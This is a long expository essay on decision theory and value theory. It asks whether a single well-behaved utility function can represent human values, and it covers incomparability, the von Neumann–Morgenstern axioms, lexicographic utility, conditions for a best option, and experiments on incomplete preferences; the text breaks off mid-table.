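# Whether a universal measure of value exists: well-behaved utility functions against incomparable values and values without a maximum

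## What a universal measure of value would have to do

A universal measure of value would be a single scale that gives every way the world could turn out a number, with a higher number always meaning a better world. Economists and philosophers often reason as if such a scale existed in principle. When they weigh a policy that saves lives against one that saves money, or ask what a rational person would choose under risk, they attach a number to each result and look for the largest. They call such an assignment of numbers a utility function. The subject belongs to ethics and to decision theory, the study of how a person's choices should fit her beliefs and values.

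Not everyone thinks the numbers can exist. In a 1958 lecture, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin suggested that different kinds of liberty may clash as absolute values with no common measure, and Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the modern debate back to him. The worry has since grown into a dilemma. A measure that ranks every outcome, puts meaningful distances between them and picks out a best one may match the values of very few people, but one loosened enough to match people's values may leave many outcomes unranked and pick out no best one. How far each of these claims is true depends on exactly what the measure is required to do.

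### Every outcome, or every person

"Universal" can mean that the measure covers every outcome. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything relevant to value, such as who lives, what they know, and which species and cities survive. Full coverage is plausible for a narrow range of outcomes but much less plausible for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts an investor, who can plausibly compare any two portfolios, with someone who has to say whether it is better for two more people in the world to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. It is questionable whether the second person must have an answer.

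"Universal" can also mean that the measure holds for every person, which is separate from whether it ranks every outcome. One person might rank all outcomes in a way that nobody else shares. Nearly everyone would have an emergency room treat gunshot wounds before sprained ankles (an example from Andersson and Herlitz), but that agreement settles very little about how other outcomes compare.

The phrase "holds for every person" is also ambiguous. It might mean that everyone accepts the ranking, or that the ranking is correct about what is better overall, whatever people think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that one person's preferences and impersonal betterness do not seem to differ in their formal properties, so the word "ranking" can serve for either. But a survey of what people prefer is direct evidence of whether they accept a ranking, and only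 indirect evidence of whether it is correct.

### Four results of a comparison

A ranking is the relation "at least as good as" between outcomes. Outcome A is better than B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and worse if the reverse is true. A and B are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is.

A ranking is complete if, of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. Length and weight order things in the same way: of any two planks, one is longer or they are equally long. This is also true of real numbers, which is why they measure planks so well. Andersson and Herlitz conclude that if one outcome can be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another, then real numbers cannot represent value accurately.

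Philosophers have collected many pairs in which neither item may be at least as good as the other, such as Mozart and Michelangelo as artists, or the loss of the pyramids of Giza and the loss of the giant panda. Someone's failure to rank a pair does not prove much on its own, since she may not have thought about it or may lack a fact that would decide it. Philosophers disagree about whether any pair would remain unranked after full information and reflection.

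Incomparable outcomes are different from ties. If two careers are exactly equally good, a slight improvement to one must make it better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reports the philosopher Joseph Raz's case of a person choosing between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one, so the original two do not seem to be equally good.

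Incomparable outcomes are also easy to confuse with incommensurable values. Two values are incommensurable if they share no cardinal scale that could measure how much better one thing is than another. The word comes from geometry. The ancient Greeks, who did not recognise irrational numbers, could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but they could not express how much longer as a ratio of whole numbers. The two lengths were therefore incommensurable but still comparable. Sen (2016) makes the same point in *Reason and Justice* with the example of someone who loves bananas and hates apples, and who can easily choose between them without a common unit. The literature uses the two words inconsistently, and Raz himself treats them as synonyms.

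### What the numbers mean

If a ranking of finitely many outcomes is complete and consistent, we can assign each outcome a number so that better outcomes get higher numbers. This assignment is called an ordinal utility function. Only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well.

Knowing the order of outcomes is enough to choose between certain outcomes, but not between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives even odds on outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds on outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But numbering the top outcome 10 instead of 5 would keep the same order and change the averages to 3 and 5, making the second gamble look better.

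A cardinal utility function rules out this kind of renumbering. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome defines a cardinal function as one for which ratios of differences between its numbers are significant, but the zero and the unit are not. Temperature scales work this way. The step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, although every number has changed.

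Decision theorists construct such a scale for value using lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, provided that her preferences over lotteries meet the conditions stated in decision theory's representation theorems.

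| | Original scale | Times 4, plus 1 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5625 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Step from Amsterdam to Bangkok, divided by step from Bangkok to Cardiff | 3 | 3 | about 1.3 |

All three columns put the cities in the same order, so they are the same ordinal scale. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 also preserves the ratio of the steps, so the result is the same cardinal scale in different units. Squaring changes that ratio, which produces a different cardinal scale.

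Broome complains that economists use "utility" both for a number that represents a person's preferences and for how well off she is, and then switch from one to the other. He quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who saw the problem in 1951. We could replace the traveller's numbers with their squares and describe exactly the same behaviour by saying that she maximises the expected square root of her utility. The original scale is more convenient, but that gives it no special ethical authority. It represents how she would gamble over cities, so it does not follow that going to Bangkok instead of Amsterdam does her three times as much good as going to Cardiff instead of Bangkok.

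The scale also applies only to her. A second traveller might rank the cities in the same order and accept the same lotteries, yet see Cardiff as only the least bad option, while she would be delighted to go there. Their preferences don't show which of them would gain more from the trip. A measure can therefore cover every outcome for each person separately without allowing comparisons between people.

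### Two ways to have no best option

An option is a maximum if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. The same options meet both definitions when the ranking is complete, but an incomplete ranking can have a maximal option that is not a maximum, as Sen stresses (he says "optimal" for a maximum).

Suppose option A scores (3,1) and option B scores (1,3) on two unweighted criteria. The scores alone support only a ranking by Pareto dominance, in which one option beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A is better on the first criterion and B on the second, so neither dominates, and they are not equal either, since neither is at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, because no option beats them, but there is no maximum, because neither is at least as good as every other option. The scores can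 still rule out an option C with (1,1), which both A and B dominate. Weights would make A and B comparable. With equal weights, both total 4 and each is a maximum. With double weight on the first criterion, A wins by 7 to 5.

Options judged by two criteria can still be comparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who prefers 3 apples and 4 oranges to 5 apples and 2 oranges, and is indifferent between her choice and 1 apple and 7 oranges. Her preferences contain a rate of exchange between apples and oranges, which the scores on the two criteria alone lack. Two bundles would be incomparable for her only if she neither preferred one to the other nor was indifferent between them.

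In Sen's own, higher-stakes case, Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen holds that Ashraf may reason as far as he can and still judge that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. He can make some comparisons, since he would give up Nineveh before he gave up the whole of Syria. If both rescues are better than anything else he could do, he has reason to carry out one of them, but no decisive reason to choose one over the other.

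If options are valued like the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with larger numbers better, every pair is comparable and every difference has a definite size. But there is no maximum, because every number is followed by a better one. There is no maximal option either, so an agent facing this menu cannot choose something that no other option beats, as Ashraf can. A ceiling on value would not necessarily help, since the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on stays below 1 but has no largest member.

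A set of options can therefore lack a maximum for two independent reasons, incomparability and endless improvement, which need different remedies. Supplying the missing comparisons between A and B produces a best option, but the whole numbers would still have no maximum. Limiting the options to a finite number gives the whole numbers a maximum but leaves A and B incomparable. The dilemma conflates the two problems by attributing the missing best option to a measure too loose to rank everything. Even a measure that ranked every option would give no best one if the options went on improving forever.

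### The dilemma as a claim to test

What the builder of the measure wants comes to five requirements:

1. Completeness: of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Consistency: the comparisons fit together. Above all they are transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Cardinal differences: the sizes of the gaps between outcomes mean something.
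4. A best option: the measure reaches a maximum on the options at hand.
5. Agreement: the measure fits the values that people hold.

A utility function is well-behaved if it assigns real numbers and meets everything on this list except agreement. Being well-behaved is easy, and so is achieving a kind of agreement, but it is hard to do both at once. Ranking outcomes by the number of trees in the world is complete, transitive and cardinal, with a maximum on any finite menu, but it is absurd as a measure of value. A useless ranking, on which all outcomes are incomparable, achieves a kind of agreement because it never puts any two outcomes in the wrong order.

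Some economists define preference as whatever a person chooses, which makes her preferences complete automatically, because she has to choose something. But a ranking obtained this way doesn't answer the question of whether she judged the thing she took to be better, equal or beyond comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require less than completeness. They allow gaps in a person's ranking as long as she could fill them without breaking the other rules of rationality.

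A more practical defence of consistency is that people with inconsistent preferences can lose money through trades they want to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. She trades A for C, C for B and then B for A, and ends with the stamp she began with and 30 cents less.

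The dilemma has recent advocates, some of whom write about which values to give AI systems. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, held that utility functions have problems when someone pursues several independent objectives that do not reduce to one another. Spizzirri (2025) goes further in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function puts all outcomes in one order and Berlin's pluralism denies that such an order exists. In his view, anyone who builds one anyway must weight the values arbitrarily, switch between orders as the context changes and so violate transitivity, or capture a fragment of human value and present it as the whole.

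This argument is missing a premise. Berlin's claim, as Spizzirri presents it, is that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure. To conclude that outcomes have no complete order, one must also assume that things without a common measure cannot be ranked. That is false as a general rule, because the diagonal of a square is longer than its side even though the two have no common measure. It might still be true of liberty and mercy, but that needs a separate argument, which cases like Ashraf's might provide.

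Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the looser measure a mathematical basis by developing a theory of utility for rankings that leave some options uncompared. Spizzirri grants that keeping a set of undominated options is better than forcing everything into one number, but he thinks it only postpones the problem. Someone eventually has to act on one of those options, and she will either apply a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or hand each decision to human judgment. Sen would not accept that picking is a failure of rationality. On his view, a person who takes one of these maximal options has chosen as rationally as she needs to, and anyone who demands a best option has to justify that demand.

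## Turning one person's ranking into numbers

A person who can rank every outcome does not necessarily have a utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complains that finance textbooks encourage the belief that she must, and criticises Fama and Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity are enough on their own. They are enough if the outcomes can be put in a list, even an endless one. If outcomes vary continuously, her ranking must meet a further condition, and for the distances between the numbers to mean anything, her preferences over lotteries must meet conditions too. Each of these conditions rules out some values that a person might hold.

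### Keeping the order

Suppose the outcomes can be put in a list. Each outcome gets 1/2 if it is better than the first outcome on the list, another 1/4 if it is better than the second, another 1/8 if it is better than the third, and so on. The total never exceeds 1. If A is better than B, then by transitivity A is better than everything B is better than. A is also better than B itself, so A gets a higher total. Two equally good outcomes are better than exactly the same outcomes, so they get the same total.

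Anyone who describes outcomes in finite strings of letters can list all the strings, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Any complete and transitive ranking of outcomes that can be listed this way has an ordinal utility function, however strange the values behind it.

But a length of life or an intensity of pain might take any real value, and no list contains all the real numbers. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves exactly what condition a complete and transitive ranking must meet to be turned into numbers in that case. There must be a countable (listable) set of landmark outcomes such that whenever one outcome is better than another, and neither is a landmark, some landmark ranks between them. On the number line, the fractions can serve as landmarks, because there is a fraction between any two different real numbers. Fishburn admits that the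 condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation.

The economist Gerard Debreu found a more natural condition in 1954. Call a ranking continuous in outcomes if small changes in outcomes never reverse a strict preference. If A is better than B, then everything close enough to A is also better than B, and everything close enough to B is also worse than A. Debreu's theorem is that a complete, transitive ranking that is continuous in outcomes has a continuous ordinal utility function, provided that the set of outcomes is not too sprawling. Either of two conditions on the set will do:

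- It is connected, meaning that it does not fall apart into separate pieces, and some countable selection of outcomes comes arbitrarily close to every outcome.
- It is second countable, meaning that a countable family of open sets is enough to build all its open sets. (An open set is one that contains, along with any point, everything close enough to that point.)

Bundles of finitely many goods in real-valued amounts meet the second condition. Debreu's first proof had a gap, which he closed in 1964.

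We can score a bundle of goods by finding an equally good bundle that contains the same amount of each good. Suppose someone always prefers more bread and more wine, and we want to score one loaf and seven bottles. She ranks one loaf and one bottle below that bundle, and seven loaves and seven bottles above it. Because her ranking is continuous, if we gradually increase both amounts together from one to seven, we must reach a bundle that is exactly as good as the original. If that happens at three loaves and three bottles, the original bundle scores 3.

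The theorem is harder to apply to all outcomes, because someone first has to say which outcomes are close together. Bundles of bread and wine have an obvious notion of closeness, but worlds that differ in which species and monuments survive do not. A ranking can be continuous under one notion of closeness and discontinuous under another.

### A ranking that no numbers fit

A lexicographic ranking shows what can go wrong. It orders all pairs of real numbers (x, y) by x, using y only to break ties, so (5, 0) beats (4, 1000), and (5, 1) beats (5, 0). The ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose some real-valued function u represented it.

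1. For every x, the pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). Between these two values there is an interval of positive length, which belongs to x.
2. If x is smaller than z, then (x, 1) is worse than (z, 0), so the whole interval belonging to x lies below the whole interval belonging to z. No two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number. Pick one for each x. Different values of x get different rationals, because their intervals do not overlap.
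4. There are uncountably many values of x and only countably many rationals, so step 3 is impossible, and u does not exist.

The proof never assumes that u is continuous, so no discontinuous function can represent the ranking either. The same problem can arise in one dimension. Fishburn ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, with the positive number winning each tie. Each positive number then ranks immediately above its negative, and each such pair needs its own interval of utility values.

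But this impossibility depends on the first value varying continuously. Someone who puts lives before money, and counts lives in whole numbers, can have an ordinal utility function. She can score an outcome as the number of lives saved plus m/(1 + m), where m is the money saved in dollars. Three lives and one dollar score 3.5, three lives and a million dollars score just under 4, and four lives with no money score 4. These scores match her ranking of outcomes, but ranking gambles by their expected score does not match her preferences. It implies that she would give up a small chance of saving a life for enough money, and she would not.

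### Scores from gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which numbers do guide gambles. The person now ranks lotteries as well as outcomes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the conditions as four axioms. Completeness and Transitivity are the same requirements as before, now applied to lotteries. The other two concern any lotteries p, q and r:

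1. Independence: take a coin, however biased, that can land tails. "Heads p, tails q" is at least as good as "heads p, tails r" exactly when q is at least as good as r.
2. Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then there is some probability at which a gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.

Unlike Debreu's condition, this last axiom concerns small changes in probability and needs no notion of closeness between outcomes. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person's ranking satisfies the four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a real number so that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) contains a computer-checked proof.

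When there are finitely many outcomes, we can score them as we did the traveller's three cities, using standard gambles between the best outcome, scored 1, and the worst, scored 0. For any outcome B in between, Continuity guarantees that some chance of the best outcome makes the gamble exactly as good as B. Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, so there is only one such chance. If it is 70%, B scores 0.7.

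Suppose that a second outcome, C, scores 0.2, and consider a coin toss between B and C. By Independence, we can replace B and C with the equally good gambles between the best and worst outcomes. The overall chance of the best outcome is then 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.45, so the coin toss is better than any outcome that scores 0.4 and worse than any that scores 0.5. The average comes from calculating her overall chance of the best outcome, so we don't need to assume that she averages utilities.

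The method works even if we don't know what the best possible outcome is, or whether there is one, because any two outcomes of different value can serve as 0 and 1. If X is better than the outcome scored 1, we ask what chance of X, with the outcome scored 0 otherwise, would be as good as getting the outcome scored 1 for certain. If the answer is 25%, then 1 = 0.25 × u(X), so X scores 4. Values with no upper limit raise the separate problem of whether such scores can rise forever.

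The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, and it is the only arbitrary thing about the scale. Suppose another function v also ranks her lotteries correctly by expected value. B is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome, so

v(B) = 0.7 × v(best) + 0.3 × v(worst) = v(worst) + 0.7 × [v(best) − v(worst)].

The same calculation works for every outcome, with its own score in place of 0.7. So v is always a × u + b, where b is v(worst) and a is the positive gap between v(best) and v(worst). Only the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, so the function is cardinal.

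### What the distances measure

If the worst outcome is no more years of life, B is ten more years, and the best outcome is twenty, a score of 0.7 for B can have two explanations. She may think the first decade is worth more than the second, in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3, or she may think the two decades are worth the same but dislike gambling with them. She would make the same choices among these lotteries either way. *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that the numbers are cardinal only with respect to the probabilities in lotteries.

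One way to get a cardinal scale without lotteries is to ask a person whether she prefers A to B more strongly than she prefers C to D. Fishburn treats this approach as a separate theory. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, also introduces comparisons of intensity through a separate axiom.

Debreu found a third way in 1960. Suppose that outcomes have at least three components that matter to her, such as health, income and friendship, and that her ranking of combinations of some components never depends on the fixed levels of the others. If her ranking is also continuous in outcomes, then, under mild conditions on the set of outcomes, she ranks them by a sum of functions, one for each component, and her ranking determines that sum except for its zero and unit. The independence condition means that no component can change the importance of another, so someone who thinks that money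 matters less to the healthy than to the sick may not meet it.

None of these theorems guarantees that the methods will agree. B might score 0.5, halfway between the worst outcome and the best, based on her answers about differences, but 0.7 based on her gambles. Both scales would fit her ranking of outcomes.

A defender of the lottery scale can reply that a measure of value is for making decisions, most of which involve risk, and that the value of a decade is just the amount of risk worth taking to get it. If gambling makes her anxious, the anxiety is part of the outcome and should already be in the score. This is a good reply if the measure only has to guide her choices. To measure how good outcomes are, the scale also requires the premise that when two lotteries have the same expected value, the safer one is never better for being safe. Someone can deny that premise and still satisfy all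 four axioms, because her caution will then show up in the curve that relates her lottery scores to her judgments of value.

### Values that the axioms exclude

Completeness rules out judgments like Ashraf's, that neither saving Nineveh nor saving a thousand people is at least as good as the other. It also covers lotteries, so he would have to compare a 31% chance of saving the city with a 4% chance of saving the people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought the axiom "very dubious", as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) note in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*. Utility theory can do without the axiom if it uses more than one score.

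Transitivity rules out some methods of comparison that seem sensible for any single pair. Suppose someone compares jobs on pay, interest and location, and prefers whichever job wins on two of the three. Job A scores 3, 2 and 1, job B scores 1, 3 and 2, and job C scores 2, 1 and 3. B beats A on interest and location, C beats B on pay and location, and A beats C on pay and interest, so her preferences form a cycle. Transitivity also rules out indifference that comes from differences too small to notice. A commuter may be indifferent to each extra second of travel but still find an extra hour much worse. Fishburn develops weaker theories for people like this commuter, whose indifference is not transitive.

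Independence rules out caring about how chances are distributed. Suppose two patients have equal need of one kidney, and it is equally good for either to get it. Independence implies that tossing a coin between them is exactly as good as handing the kidney to the first. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. They could keep the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that "the first patient gets it after a fair toss" differs from "the first patient gets it because the doctor chose him". That fits the definition of an outcome as including everything relevant to value. But the more freely they redescribe outcomes, the less the axiom constrains them, since they can explain away any apparent violation by finding a new difference between outcomes. Independence is also the axiom that economists most often relax to explain people's actual choices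 under risk.

Continuity rules out giving one value absolute priority. Shakerinava and colleagues prove this for an outcome Z so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative. Let A and B be safe outcomes, with A better than B. Continuity requires some gamble between A and Z to be exactly as good as B. But a gamble with any chance of Z is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of Z is just A, which is better than B. The person who puts lives before money violates the axiom in the same way. She prefers any chance of saving one more life to a million dollars, and the million dollars to no chance, so no probability makes the two options equally good for her.

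Continuity may exclude fewer people than profess lexicographic values. Many who say that nothing could justify a risk of death will drive across town to see a film, which suggests that they don't really hold such values. But that is evidence only about ordinary risks to one's own life. It doesn't show that everyone would accept some chance of human extinction, or of committing a murder, in return for enough entertainment. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, trace Continuity to an old theme in economics that a person will always give up some of one good for enough of another. They also report the suspicion that economists adopted it more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. Someone who believes in absolute priorities rejects this assumption, and its convenience gives her no reason to change her mind.

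### Utility as a list of numbers

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what happens if we drop Continuity and keep the other three axioms. Each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of a single number. A lottery's utility is again an average, taken separately for each place in the list, and the person compares these lists of averages lexicographically.

Blume and colleagues give the example of someone who wants above all to avoid ruin and cares about wealth only after that. The first number is 0 for ruin and 1 for any other outcome. The second is −1 for ruin and her wealth otherwise. Three gambles then compare as follows.

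| Gamble | First number | Second number | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of ruin, otherwise wealth of 1,000 | 0.99 | 989.99 | Best |
| 1% chance of ruin, otherwise wealth of 2 | 0.99 | 1.97 | Middle |
| 2% chance of ruin, otherwise wealth of 1,000 | 0.98 | 979.98 | Worst |

With n outcomes, the list never needs more than n − 1 numbers. The probabilities in a lottery must add up to 1, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely. Each useful number settles some comparisons and leaves the remaining ties in a space with at least one dimension fewer, so there are no ties left to break after n − 1 numbers. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite. Chipman proved a similar result without lotteries, showing that lexicographically ordered lists can represent any complete and transitive ranking. But Varma points out that even a countably infinite list is too short for some rankings.

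A list of numbers keeps much of what the builder wanted. Any two lotteries can be compared, the comparisons are consistent, and expected utilities still work. But the list gives no rate of exchange between the levels. If we add 1,000 times the first number to the second, the gambles in the table keep their order, because gambles that tie on the first number gain the same amount on the second. Yet the distance on the second scale between ruin and a wealth of 2 grows from 3 to 1,003. So we can't use the numbers to work out how large a loss of wealth would be as bad as ruin, which is what we should expect, since she thinks no loss of wealth would be.

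The lower values in a lexicographic ranking may also rarely affect a choice, because they matter only when the higher ones tie. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, who study how to specify goals for AI systems, an agent plans a route with safety first and reward second. The researchers made two directions equally safe at one point on the map, and there the agent takes the more rewarding one. Outside such examples, nearly everything a person does slightly changes her chance of ruin or death, so exact ties almost never occur. If she followed a lexicographic ranking with safety first, she would make nearly all her choices on safety alone.

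Repairing the ranking by treating small differences in the first value as ties breaks transitivity if the rule is applied pair by pair. Suppose she ignores differences in risk of up to half a percentage point, and three options carry risks of 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, with rewards that rise with the risk. She prefers the second option to the first and the third to the second, because she ignores the extra 0.4 points of risk and chooses the larger reward. But she prefers the first to the third, because a difference of 0.8 points is too large to ignore.

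Another response is to keep a single number but let it represent only some of a person's preferences. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on how to interpret the theorem, suggests applying it only within a given context, where utility reflects preferences comparable in strength to the strongest ones at stake. Two options with equal utility then need not be equally good, because the person may prefer one but not care enough about the difference to sacrifice any chance of the important things. This makes the theorem easier to accept for everyday decisions, but it suits a universal measure poorly, because the context of a universal measure includes everything. If the person has even one absolute priority, the measure would reflect that priority and give equal utility to options that differ only in ways she cares less about.

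A builder who wants one number per outcome could also use numbers beyond the reals. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes utilities drawn from larger number systems that contain infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. A dollar could then be worth an infinitesimal fraction of a life. This looks like a single scale again, but it has the same practical problem as a list, because infinitesimal differences matter only when the options are exactly equal in everything larger.

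### When there is a best option

Nothing so far guarantees a best option. The standard way to guarantee one is to assume that the options form a compact set, on which a continuous real-valued function always reaches a maximum. Among bundles of finitely many goods, a set is compact if it is bounded, meaning that amounts cannot grow without limit, and closed, meaning that it includes its edges. Every finite menu is also compact.

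Fishburn's example is a shopper with a fixed income who faces a positive price for every good. The bundles she can afford form a compact set, so if her utility function is continuous, one of them is at least as good as all the others. If one good is free, she can take as much of it as she likes, so the set is no longer bounded. If she also always prefers more of it, she has no best bundle.

Compactness also explains why a ceiling on value doesn't guarantee a best option. Suppose the options are worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. This set of values is bounded but not closed, because the values get as close as we like to 1 without reaching it. Adding an option worth exactly 1 would supply a maximum.

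Sometimes the option at the limit exists but is worth much less than the options approaching it. Suppose a fund does good worth 1 − 1/n if its owner spends it on day n, and no good if she never spends it. Later dates approach "never", so the set of options is compact once "never" is included. But value rises towards 1 as the date gets later and drops to 0 at "never", so the utility function is not continuous there and no day is best.

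A ranking can also have a best option without a real-valued utility function. One example is the lexicographic ranking of all pairs of real numbers from 0 to 1, inclusive. The earlier proof still applies, so no real-valued function represents this ranking, but (1, 1) is better than every other pair.

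## Testing whether people's preferences meet the conditions

Someone who gives one value absolute priority, or who cannot say whether Nineveh matters more than a thousand lives, fails at least one condition for a well-behaved utility function. Economists have tried to measure how common such people are. They either ask people whether they can rank a pair of options, or collect many choices from each person and look for contradictions. Nearly all of these experiments use small sums of money or consumer goods, because the experimenter can then give people what they choose, so they have a reason to answer carefully.

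### Saying "I don't know"

Most experiments make participants choose, so a person who cannot rank two options has no way to say so. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) gave 639 Americans online 50 comparisons between gambles. In each, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say that they did not know how they ranked them. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was.

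To discourage guessing, the researchers did not pay people for the gambles they picked. They explained that an algorithm would learn each person's preferences from her rankings, skip every comparison she had marked "don't know", and then choose for her in a new question. A guess could lead the algorithm to choose a gamble she liked less.

Thirty-nine percent of the participants said at least once that they did not know. But they said it in only about 3% of comparisons, and the participant who said it most often did so only 17 times out of 50. They do not seem to have confused not knowing with a tie. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. People tended to say they did not know when the gambles differed greatly, and to declare a tie when the gambles were more alike.

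Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of this. When the researchers told new participants the exact probabilities, 37% still said "don't know" at least once. These people knew the odds and the prizes, so they lacked a settled view of how much risk was worth taking.

The original participants also made the same 50 comparisons with only two possible answers, so they had to pick a gamble. In 14% of the cases where someone had stated a strict preference, she picked the other gamble when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in people's rankings that they do not notice. If we count everyone who said "don't know" or reversed herself, the share of people with incomplete preferences rises from 39% to 98%.

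The 98% is much weaker evidence than the 39%. Each participant stated about 45 strict preferences, so someone who had a complete ranking but slipped at random on one answer in twenty would still have about a 90% chance of reversing herself at least once. The pattern of reversals is better evidence. Participants reversed themselves most often on the comparisons that other participants said they could not make, with a correlation of about 0.8. But people might also slip more often when they only weakly prefer one gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that their data cannot separate incomplete preferences from random choice.

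### Postponing the choice or leaving it to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found it hard to choose between two attractive ones, and went home with neither. He would have bought one if the shop had not stocked the other. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) retell this story in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, where they study the same behaviour with 282 people and five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from each of 26 menus. The other group could postpone a choice, at the risk of a small fee (£1 in one experiment and 50p in another). In that group, 35% postponed at least once, and those who did postponed at about 12 menus on average.

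The people who were free to postpone also contradicted themselves less. Of that group, 71% made choices without any cycles, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. But people who postpone make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, most of the gap disappeared, leaving 61% against 57%.

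A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that forced choice causes some of the contradictions. Among the people who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were consistent, but only 47% of the least decisive third. Among those free to postpone, the indecisive were at least as consistent as the decisive. But people don't postpone only because they can't rank two options. In the first experiment, 58 people postponed at least once when the menu contained a single headset, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

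In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) wanted a test that did not depend on people admitting they could not decide. They object that the payment rule in the word-of-the-day experiment does not guarantee honest answers, and that people may postpone a choice to keep their options open. In their experiment, 218 students in Toronto bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, a student stated her probability equivalent, the chance of winning that would make a lottery as good as a bet on that shape. She could give a range instead of a single number. If the computer offered her a lottery whose chance of winning fell inside her range, she got either the lottery or the bet, with equal odds. She also had to choose between the two bets, or mix them by setting the odds of a random draw between them.

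A student who thinks the left shape has a 60% chance of being larger should answer 60% for the left and 40% for the right, and then bet on the left. Someone who gives ranges instead may still have a complete ranking, because she might like mixing the bets as a hedge against being wrong. Halevy and colleagues therefore worked out which combinations of answers a hedger with a complete ranking could give, under weak assumptions, and treated all others as a sign of incompleteness. One such sign is giving a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes and then mixing the two bets evenly.

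The students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds and mixed their bets in 63%. When they gave a range, their answers fell outside the hedger's limits 43% of the time, or in about a sixth of all rounds. Over 12 rounds, 73% of the students went outside the limits at least once, and 42% did so at least three times.

Students compared two squares, and also two rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. They picked the larger shape about equally often (58% for the squares and 55% for the rectangles), but they went outside the limits in 28% of rounds with the rectangles and 19% with the squares. A square has one length to judge and a rectangle has two, so people may find it harder to form a ranking when options differ in more than one respect, even if they choose correctly just as often.

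But all the students wanted the prize, so the gaps were in their beliefs about the shapes, not in their values. The same is true of an earlier experiment in Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019). People chose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or let a random device choose for them. About half behaved as if they ranked one option above another only when it was better under every probability they took seriously. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, a follow-up found that about a third of the people who had repeatedly used the random device were always willing to pay a little for it. Those people may enjoy randomising. But half of the repeat users would never pay, which makes more sense if they used the device because they could not rank the options.

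### How far people are from consistent choice

Experimenters who look for contradictions need to tell serious ones from trivial ones. They usually use an efficiency index devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a shopper who always prefers more fruit to less spends £20 on fruit on each of two days.

| | Monday's prices (apples £1, pears £2) | Tuesday's prices (apples £2, pears £1) |
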